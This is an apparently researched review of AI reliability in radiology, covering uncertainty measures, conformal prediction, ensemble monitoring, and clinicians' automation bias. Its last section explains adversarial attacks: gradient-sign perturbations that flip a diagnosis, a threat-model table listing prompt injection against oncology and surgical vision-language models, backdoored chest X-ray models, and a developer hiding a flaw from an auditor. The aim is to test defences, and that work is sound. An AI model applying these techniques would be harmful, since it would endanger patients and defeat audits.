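Suppose five networks give one scan the scores 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.53, and another scan 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. Both average 0.50, but all five networks score the first scan as ambiguous, while their scores for the second conflict. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as motion artefacts, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and is greatest for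 rare tumour subtypes. Clinicians might therefore repeat a blurred scan but ask a specialist about a rare tumour.

Software often reduces the average score $p$ to a single measure of uncertainty, its entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.9 and about 0.08 at 0.99. Entropy depends only on the average score, so it is the same for both scans in the example. A tool that reports only entropy can't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

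Monte Carlo dropout requires control of the network as it runs, and a deep ensemble requires the network's design and training data, so normally only the vendor can offer either. Some vendors are starting to add confidence scores. The Siemens Healthineers prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested combines a calibrated score, which reflects the distance from the threshold, with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. The result ranges from 50% (low confidence) to 100%.

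Tombach and colleagues tried treating every output with a confidence below 60% as suspicious. In 2,960 head CTs, this sent 73 more scans to a radiologist and reduced the number of missed bleeds by three, to 16. (The counts in the paper's text and tables differ slightly.) About 4% of the extra reviews found a bleed, whereas fewer than 1% of all negative outputs were missed bleeds, so the score is informative. But most of the missed bleeds had a confidence of 60% or more, so a clinician relying on the score would have had no warning of them. The researchers also chose the 60% cut-off using the same scans they evaluated it on, which tends to overstate the benefit.

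### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one.

The developer first picks an error target, such as 10%, and collects calibration cases, which are scans with known diagnoses that were not used in training. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly on it. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for the correct diagnosis. If a scan shows a bleed and the model gave "bleed" a score of 0.8, the nonconformity score is 0.2.

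The developer then sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes one of them as the cut-off. With $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, its position in the list is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a 10% target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest nonconformity score. The reason is simple. If the new patient comes from the same population, the patient's own nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 others. The probability that it falls in the first 90 is 90%.

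For a new scan, the software keeps every diagnosis whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off. If the nonconformity score is one minus the model's score for a diagnosis, a cut-off of 0.70 keeps every diagnosis that the model scores at 0.30 or higher.

| Score for "bleed" | Score for "no bleed" | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | Bleed |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | No bleed |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Both, so a radiologist has to decide |

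A weak model still meets the target, but it often has to return both answers to do so. The number of calibration cases limits how strict the target can be. With 99 cases, the lowest possible target is 1%, which uses the largest nonconformity score as the cut-off. To meet a stricter target, the software would have to include every diagnosis for every patient.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular department will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90% by chance.

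A tool can also meet its promised average error rate while doing poorly on the patients who matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the set leaves out the correct diagnosis for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. The total of 100 errors matches the promised rate, but the tool has failed 80% of the patients with bleeds.

A single clear answer can have less than a 90% chance of being right, even when the guarantee holds across all patients. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the patients who get one answer. If 500 of the 1,000 patients get both diagnoses and 500 get one, then 100 of the 500 clear answers are wrong, or 20%. Clinicians need this error rate, and the department has to measure it separately.

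Mondrian conformal prediction fixes part of the problem by using a separate cut-off for each group, such as scans with a bleed and scans without, so that the target applies within each group. Each group needs enough cases. Antulov and colleagues found a bleed in 7.5% of emergency head CTs. At that rate, a department would need about 1,320 consecutive scans to collect 99 with a bleed.

Every version assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. In the example above, the tool was wrong for 80% of patients with a bleed and about 6% of the others. If the hospital moved it to a ward where 35% of patients have a bleed, the error rate would rise from 10% to 32%, and the output would not show it. Separate cut-offs for the two groups would protect against a change in prevalence, but not against a new scanner or a different type of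 bleed. Software that flags out-of-distribution scans can catch only some of these changes.

### Conformal prediction for brain haemorrhage

Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, applied the Mondrian version to 491 head CTs from New Delhi that three senior radiologists had labelled. They called a scan with bleeding "definite" if the three agreed on it and "challenging" if they didn't. They trained a detector on the definite scans and calibrated it on 1,546 other definite slices, with separate groups for the presence and absence of five types of bleed. The software marked a slice as challenging if the prediction set contained both the presence and the absence of one type, or more than one type.

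It flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 challenging slices (99.7%) and none of the 1,545 definite test slices. Such a flag would be useful because the detector's sensitivity was 92.7% on the definite slices but only 14.5% on the challenging ones.

The near-perfect separation probably overstates how well the method would work in a hospital. The researchers tried 441 combinations of two cut-offs and picked the one that worked best on the definite test slices, whereas the conformal guarantee requires an error target fixed in advance. They also counted slices rather than patients. Shafie and colleagues explain, for mammograms, that several images from one examination are not independent, and that treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Finally, the researchers tested the flags only on scans with bleeding or disputed bleeding, but most scans in a hospital show none. The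 detector wrongly reported a bleed in 25% of slices from scans without bleeding, and the paper gives no flag rate for these slices.

Performance fell on outside data. On an international collection of scans, with the cut-offs from New Delhi, sensitivity was 70.3% and specificity 68.0%.

### Monitoring a closed product from outside

Hospitals mostly use products that they can't open, which rules out several of these methods.

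| Method | What it requires | Can a hospital use it on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Scores and confirmed diagnoses for past local scans | Yes, if the product shows its score |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Control of the network as it runs | No |
| Deep ensemble | The network's design and training data | No |
| Conformal prediction | Scores and confirmed diagnoses for calibration cases | Yes, if the product shows its score |
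| Separate monitoring models | Labelled scans to train them | Yes, even with a yes/no label |

The last row describes the ensembled monitoring model that Fang and colleagues built at Stanford to check the FDA-cleared bleed detector. They trained five networks of different designs to detect bleeds, using 18,370 head CTs from a public dataset. Each network reads the same scan as the product and gives a yes/no answer. The measure of confidence is the share of the five that agree with the product, from 0% to 100%. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist sees this measure as red, yellow or green.

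The researchers tested this on 2,919 head CTs from their own institution. All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, and the product was right on 1,479 of them (91%). On the other 1,302 scans, at least one network disagreed, and the product was right on 848 (65%). Without the monitor, a user would know only that the product was right on 80% of all scans.

Positive and negative outputs differ so much that a clinician should look at them separately.

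| Product's output | Networks that agreed | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five | 632 | 21 | 97% |
| Bleed | Four or fewer | 151 | 39 | 79% |
| No bleed | All five | 847 | 117 | 88% |
| No bleed | Four or fewer | 697 | 415 | 63% |

Full agreement on a bleed is strong evidence, but full agreement on "no bleed" is weaker, because 117 of the 964 patients with that result had a bleed. These missed bleeds made up most of the 138 errors that passed with full agreement.

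These counts come from the preprint of May 2025. The abstract of the version that *npj Digital Medicine* published in October 2025, also by Fang and colleagues, gives the same number of scans. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, a summary of the published study, puts the errors that escaped detection at 4%, as the preprint does. (The 138 errors are closer to 5% of the scans.)

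A hospital copying the method would have to train the monitoring networks for each task. In the preprint, the monitor detected errors better as networks were added, from one up to four or five, and as the training data grew to about 10,000 scans, after which the gains levelled off. Stanford HAI also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data. For some patients, full agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that the output is correct.

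### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

In the test sample, 45% of the patients had a bleed, far more than in most departments. We can use the counts to estimate the results in other departments if the product and the monitor perform as they did in the test, both on patients with bleeds and on those without. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, assuming an alert whenever at least one of the five networks disagrees.

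| Prevalence | Alerts on "bleed" outputs | Product wrong | Alerts on "no bleed" outputs | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 | 17 (33%) | 399 | 95 (24%) |
| 15% | 38 | 21 (55%) | 417 | 47 (11%) |
| 5% | 29 | 23 (80%) | 429 | 16 (4%) |

As bleeds become rarer, more of the positive outputs are false alarms, so an alert on a positive output becomes more useful. An alert on a negative output becomes less useful, because at 5% prevalence a radiologist would have to review about 27 scans flagged this way to find one missed bleed, compared with about four at 30%.

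Fang and colleagues therefore used stricter rules. They lowered confidence in a positive output only if at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and in a negative output only if none did. For positive outputs, reviewing the low-confidence cases raised accuracy by a relative 4.7%, 11% and 38% at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, while fewer than 1% of cases led to an unnecessary review. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the product's positive outputs are right, so a 38% gain would raise this to about 63%. For negative outputs at 5% prevalence, the gain was 0.41% and the rate of unnecessary reviews was 1.4%, so the alerts probably weren't worth the extra reviews. All these gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that a radiologist who reviews a flagged scan is always right.

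At Stanford, bleeds were rarest among emergency patients, and only inpatients had a prevalence as high as 30%. Stanford Medicine and Carey, however, both describe 30% as the prevalence in an emergency department. A hospital that followed these summaries might turn on alerts for negative outputs in its emergency department, where they could do more harm than good, so each department has to use its own prevalence.

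An ordinary emergency department can have far more false alarms than the Stanford sample suggests. Antulov and colleagues ran another commercial detector, RAPID ICH, on 844 consecutive emergency scans from Denmark, and only 55 of its 258 positive outputs (21.3%) were right. Low prevalence was only part of the cause, because specificity was just 74%. At 95% specificity, about 59% of the positive outputs would have been right. A first-year radiology resident reading the same scans had higher sensitivity, and 45.5% of the resident's positive readings were right. The study used version 1.0 of the software, from 2021, and the manufacturer has since reported much better figures for version 3.0.

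### Errors that models share

The five monitoring networks' errors are not independent of the product's, even though the researchers trained the networks separately from it. Suppose each network were wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the product and of the other networks. All five would then confirm a given error by the product with a probability of $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. At that rate, there would probably be no case among the product's 592 errors where all five confirmed the error. There were 138, or 23%.

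This is because some scans are hard for any network. The 138 errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. In a subset of 281 scans annotated in detail by radiologists, the volume of the bleed had by far the most influence on agreement when a bleed was present. The monitor is therefore most reassuring about large bleeds, which a radiologist would rarely miss anyway.

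Similar training data can add to the problem. The vendor doesn't disclose how it trained the product, so it may have used the same public dataset as the monitoring networks. If that dataset has wrong labels for some kind of scan, all six models could have learned the same mistake. Of RAPID ICH's 203 false alarms, 71 came from thickened membranes around the brain and 58 from calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, a tissue inside the brain's fluid spaces. Both are common in older patients, and a monitor trained on too few examples of them would probably make the same mistakes.

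Fang and colleagues recognise that full agreement on a wrong output could give clinicians false confidence. They suggest training the monitor on artificial examples of difficult cases. For now, agreement among all five networks is a reason to be more confident in an output, but not to skip reading the scan. At a prevalence of 5%, their counts imply that about 2.2% of negative outputs miss a bleed, compared with about 0.9% of those with which all five networks agree.

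### Leaving some scans to the tool and others to people

A measure of confidence is most useful if it changes who reads the scan. In the simplest form of deferral, the tool handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a clinician. The review of cancer imaging describes systems that flag the most uncertain cases, often the 20% with the highest entropy, and reports that this improves accuracy by more than 8%. Some of this gain is to be expected, because handing difficult cases to a skilled reader would improve almost any tool's results.

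Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested this approach on 41,469 screening mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. They set the cut-offs on half of the women and evaluated the strategy on the other half. The model estimated the probability of cancer, then calculated its uncertainty from the entropy of that estimate for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, the model's output alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

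| | Two radiologists for every woman | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The model's AUROC was 0.96 on mammograms where its prediction was certain and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty separated the easier cases from the harder ones. According to RSNA, the model would have given a confident negative result for only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the model would save radiologists less work in a younger population. The study was retrospective, so nobody has yet shown that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as well once the easier ones were removed. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram.

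Radiologists and software can also share the uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compares several ways to do so in a retrospective study of 35,709 patients. In uncertain cases, counting a finding if either the radiologist or the tool reported it raised the AUROC from 0.83, for radiologists alone, to 0.88, sensitivity from 54.8% to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. The higher specificity is surprising because this rule can only add positive findings to the radiologist's own, so part of the improvement must come from some other effect of the tool.

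Shafie and colleagues ask how many mammograms a tool can dismiss without a radiologist while keeping a statistical limit on missed cancers. Their method recalculates the dismissal threshold during training and penalises the model when an image with cancer comes close to it. With a target of keeping 98% of cancers for review, the model dismissed 19.7% of examinations in a Canadian dataset and 14.3% in an American and Australian one. When trained on the American and Australian data and tested on the Canadian data, it dismissed 13.0%, about a third fewer than when it was trained on Canadian data.

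The limit itself is an upper bound, at 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations. If a hospital dismisses $n$ examinations and later finds no cancer in any of them, the bound is

$$1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 examinations, the bound is 4.6 cancers per 1,000, about half the cancer rate among all the women in the Dutch study. To bring it below 1 per 1,000, the hospital would have to follow up about 4,600 dismissed women without finding any cancer. As with conformal prediction, the result applies only to women like those in the sample and doesn't give a probability for any one of them.

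## How clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice

Passing uncertain scans to a radiologist prevents errors only if the radiologist judges them well after seeing the tool's output. Automation bias makes this doubtful, because it can lead a clinician to report a harmless spot that the tool marked or overlook a tumour that the tool missed. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithmic aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether readers and tools catch each other's mistakes.

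To study how clinicians respond to AI advice, researchers give them scans with known diagnoses, together with advice that is sometimes wrong. Some simulate the AI by writing the advice themselves, which lets them choose the number and type of errors. Others use a real product, whose errors are more realistic.

### A simulated mammography tool

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. For each mammogram, they showed the radiologists a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which was in fact simulated. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

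| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A department that checked its junior readers only on cases where the tool was right could easily miss the problem. The inexperienced readers chose a different category in about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, so they weren't simply copying the tool. But they were more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high, which can lead to unnecessary further tests.

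These numbers don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct advice, the harm of wrong advice, and perhaps a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. The run of correct suggestions at the start probably increased the readers' trust. The interface could display a heat map, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but the experiment had no group without one, so the heat map's effect is unknown.

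### Commercial tools with false alarms and missed cancers

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a commercial product that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. Comparing each reader's aided and unaided judgments of the same arteries isolates the effect of the advice.

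The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements at the falsely marked spots without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, compared with 9 times without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both with and without the software. With only three readers in each group, one unusually cautious or confident person could change these results a lot.

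The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant. However, Kim and colleagues chose scans with false alarms and correct detections, not scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. Many of the readers said they trusted the software to have high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

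In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool misses a cancer. Ten breast screening readers in the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product. The product had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. Eye tracking also showed fewer fixations per second on these mammograms with the tool (0.44 instead of 0.47), which fits a less thorough search, but the change is very small.

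False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool gives each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the tool, but only two did with it.

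All ten readers used the tool in the second round, so practice or a change in their caution could explain some of these differences. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening. Even so, the two studies suggest that experience protects readers better against false alarms than against misses. An expert can examine a marked artery and recognise a normal branch, but has no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer.

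Readers can accept many of a tool's errors even when it helps them on average. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that AI support raised readers' AUROC from 0.689 to 0.900 and saved 17 seconds per image. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers accepted 70% of its misses and roughly three quarters of its false alarms.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

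The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Automation bias may have caused some missed cancers, but the benefits were larger.

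Whether this is true of another tool depends partly on how many cancers it misses. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers, and its failure to flag them lowers readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points. To offset this, readers' sensitivity on the other 90% must rise by about 3.6 points. If the tool misses 25% of cancers, it must rise by about 10.7 points. Inexperienced readers have more room for such gains than experts do.

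Clinicians also need to know whether they or the tool is more likely to be right when they disagree. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the tool was usually right. Consultants were right in 45.5% of their disagreements with it, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. By contrast, in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bone disease, radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 situations where at least five of them contradicted the tool.

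These results don't conflict. Five radiologists who independently reach the same opinion are less likely to have made a careless mistake than a single radiologist is, and the fracture tool was reading bones altered by a rare disease. A junior reader who always overruled the Singapore tool would have been wrong roughly two times in three, so some deference is sensible. It becomes a problem when the reader defers just as readily on cases where the tool is wrong.

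Readers sometimes correct an AI's mistakes more often than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares AI with a radiologist as the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it had lower specificity than the human first readers.

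### Whether explanations help readers reject wrong outputs

The dispute over explanations depends on whether they help clinicians notice errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. JAMA published the experiment in 2023, and Malcom and Smith describe it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

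The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. The table shows how it changed with AI advice.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
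|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as an explanation should when a model relies on a shortcut. The clinicians' accuracy still remained far below its level without AI. With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher among clinicians who saw heat maps than among those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped a little, but even the upper end of that range is smaller than the loss the biased predictions caused. The participants were not radiologists, who might have recognised an irrelevant region more easily.

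Another randomised experiment tested 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, on chest X-rays with simulated advice. Each physician saw eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. With correct advice, the physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with examples. With wrong advice, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

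The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Boxes are apparently persuasive because they give the reader something specific to look at, which saves time when the advice is correct. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than a diagnosis alone. It also had far fewer cases with wrong advice, which makes a real difference between the explanations harder to detect.

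In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real neural network that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. They gave three examinations each to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. The participants first judged the images alone, then saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and then the network's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but it did not help when the AI was wrong or when students judged examinations that showed disease.

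None of these experiments found that explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. This supports the researchers who prefer rigorous validation to explanations. Explanations may still be useful, because correct advice helped clinicians somewhat more with some explanations than with others.

### Trust and accuracy

Many studies measure whether explanations increase clinicians' trust, but more trust only helps if the output is right. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

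Two studies in the review show that trust and accuracy don't always change together. Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without annotations to 223 doctors. The annotations improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't radiologists, but had little or no effect on anyone's trust. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 clinicians using decision support for chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more willing to accept a recommendation, but no better at recognising a wrong one.

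Clinicians may also trust a tool mainly because it agrees with them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed a network's heat maps and diagnoses to 12 UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. The radiographers disagreed with the heat maps on abnormal examinations 45.8% of the time, but their majority opinion matched the AI's diagnosis in 26 of 30 examinations. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with it. A reader who trusts a tool for this reason will also feel reassured when both are wrong. The study used the radiographers' majority opinion as the reference standard, so it can't show whether they trusted the correct outputs more.

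AI advice may reassure clinicians without making them look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing a tool's output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave mixed reasons, including that the tool had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Asking readers how much they trust a tool, or how sure they feel, therefore tells a department little about how well they use it.

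### Reading order, confidence displays and training

A clinician can look at the output before the scan or after it. When Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's marks first, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. However, a clinician who does this no longer has an independent opinion to compare with the output. In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends forming an opinion first and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on the tool's answer.

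The experiments raise some doubt that this is enough. The 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment opened the image before they saw the advice, yet only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right when the advice was wrong. They didn't have to write down a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and a written opinion may be harder to abandon. But Rainey and colleagues' 94 participants did record an answer first, and the feedback didn't help them when the AI was wrong. None of these experiments randomly assigned readers to one order or the other, so they can't show which order is safer.

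Reading the scan first loses the 43 seconds per scan that Kim and colleagues' readers saved, and adds the time needed to consider the output, about 20 seconds per case in the chest X-ray experiment. For 40 scans a day, the difference would be about 42 minutes. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different scans and tools.

Showing the tool's confidence takes less time, but readers may not use the number as intended. The chest X-ray experiment displayed random confidence levels between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than examples did only when the displayed confidence was low, and helped other physicians more only when it was high. Confidence scores on marks can't warn a reader about a cancer that the tool left unmarked. Marks also take time to check. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms without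 marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though mammograms with many marks may simply be harder to read.

Training adds no time at the workstation. However, Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. The trial shows that training doesn't eliminate the problem, but not whether training reduces it. Practice without the tool may also matter. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopy without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes could explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, reading the scan before seeing the AI's output will gradually protect less well against wrong advice.

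Dratsch also suggests making clinicians feel accountable for their decisions, but this could lead to unnecessary follow-up of false alarms. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

### A reading routine

A clinician can combine these safeguards into a short routine, although most of its steps rest on reasoning rather than direct tests.

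| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the whole scan and write down a finding before opening the output. | Untested in these experiments, which didn't compare reading orders. Pesapane recommends it. |
| 2. If the tool marks something, look for a visible sign of disease there, and don't count the mark or heat map as a sign. | Partly tested. The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted false alarms, but explanations did not reliably help others to do so. |
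| 3. If the tool reports nothing, keep your own positive finding unless a second look at the scan changes your mind. | Untested as a remedy. Taib and colleagues measured the harm it is meant to prevent. |
| 4. If you still disagree with the tool and have little experience with such scans, ask a senior colleague who hasn't seen the output. | Partly tested. Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in two studies, but neither tested hiding the output from a colleague. |
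| 5. Record each disagreement and compare it with the final diagnosis. | Untested in these experiments. Pesapane recommends it as a way to learn where a tool fails locally. |

The colleague in step 4 should not see the output because a shared source of advice makes readers agree more, whether or not they are right. In the fetal ultrasound study, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% with AI. Step 1 isn't fully possible with a tool that moves urgent scans up the queue, since a scan's position already reveals the output, but the clinician can still write down a finding before opening the marked slices.

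## Testing a tool against adversarial inputs

Reading the scan before opening the tool's output protects a clinician only if the scan is genuine. Someone may have altered it on its way from the scanner to exploit the tool's weaknesses. A scan altered this way is an adversarial input, which is different from the unusual but genuine scans that input checks are meant to detect.

### Why a small change can flip an output

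A model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products is enough to show the effect:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose a healthy patient's scan has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and $z$ comes to −0.5. The sigmoid function turns this into a score of 38%. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to $z$, but 10,000 of them add 1. This raises $z$ to 0.5 and the score to 62%, so at a threshold of 50% the tool reports a disease the patient doesn't have. On a display with 256 grey levels, no pixel changes by more than about two and a half levels.

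Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model. About half the changes raise the sum and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01 instead of 1. A tool that performs well on noisy scans can therefore still fail on an adversarial one.

A neural network isn't a simple weighted sum, but the gradient gives the local equivalent of a weight for each pixel. The standard one-step test uses only the sign of that gradient:

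$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the scan, $y$ the correct diagnosis, $L$ the loss, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed in any pixel. The step moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot. The iterated form takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and keeping every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. It usually finds more errors than the one-step test. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) used it on a chest X-ray model trained on 191,027 images. Changes invisible to the eye easily misled the model, and its accuracy dropped drastically as $\varepsilon$ increased.

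### Who could alter a scan, and where

A threat model sets out who might attack, at what point, with what access and for what reason. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) trace a scan's route and find several weak points, starting with the unprotected discs on which outside clinics send images to a hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) add the connection between an endoscope and the computer that analyses its video. The table combines the scenarios from both papers with those of Han and colleagues and other researchers.

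| Who | Where the change happens | Access they need | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone handling scans from an outside clinic | On the disc or server that carries the scans | The image files | Insurance fraud |
| An intruder or malicious insider | On the hospital network, between scanner and tool | The right to change stored or passing files | Extortion, or disruption on behalf of a state |
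| A company testing a drug | In follow-up scans, before software measures the tumours | The image files | Approval of the drug |
| Someone intercepting a clinician's request | Between the browser and an outside AI provider | A malicious browser extension | Extortion or disruption |
| A developer | In the model, during training | Training data and weights | Hiding a flaw from an auditor |

An outsider can also attack a model by slipping altered images into its training data. *Explainability Matters* (2021) examines backdoor attacks of this kind on chest X-ray models, in which a planted pattern later triggers the wrong output.

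An attacker who knows the model's weights can do far more damage than one who doesn't. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered X-rays to flip the outputs of models they had trained themselves. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, which means that the models ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. The team also made altered images using three of its own models and gave them to a vendor's research prototype, whose weights it didn't have. The prototype's average AUROC dropped by 8.6%. Errors do carry over from one model to another, but much less reliably. (In both experiments the alterations also had to leave the heat map nearly unchanged, so an attack without that restriction might do more harm.)

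### How likely an attack is

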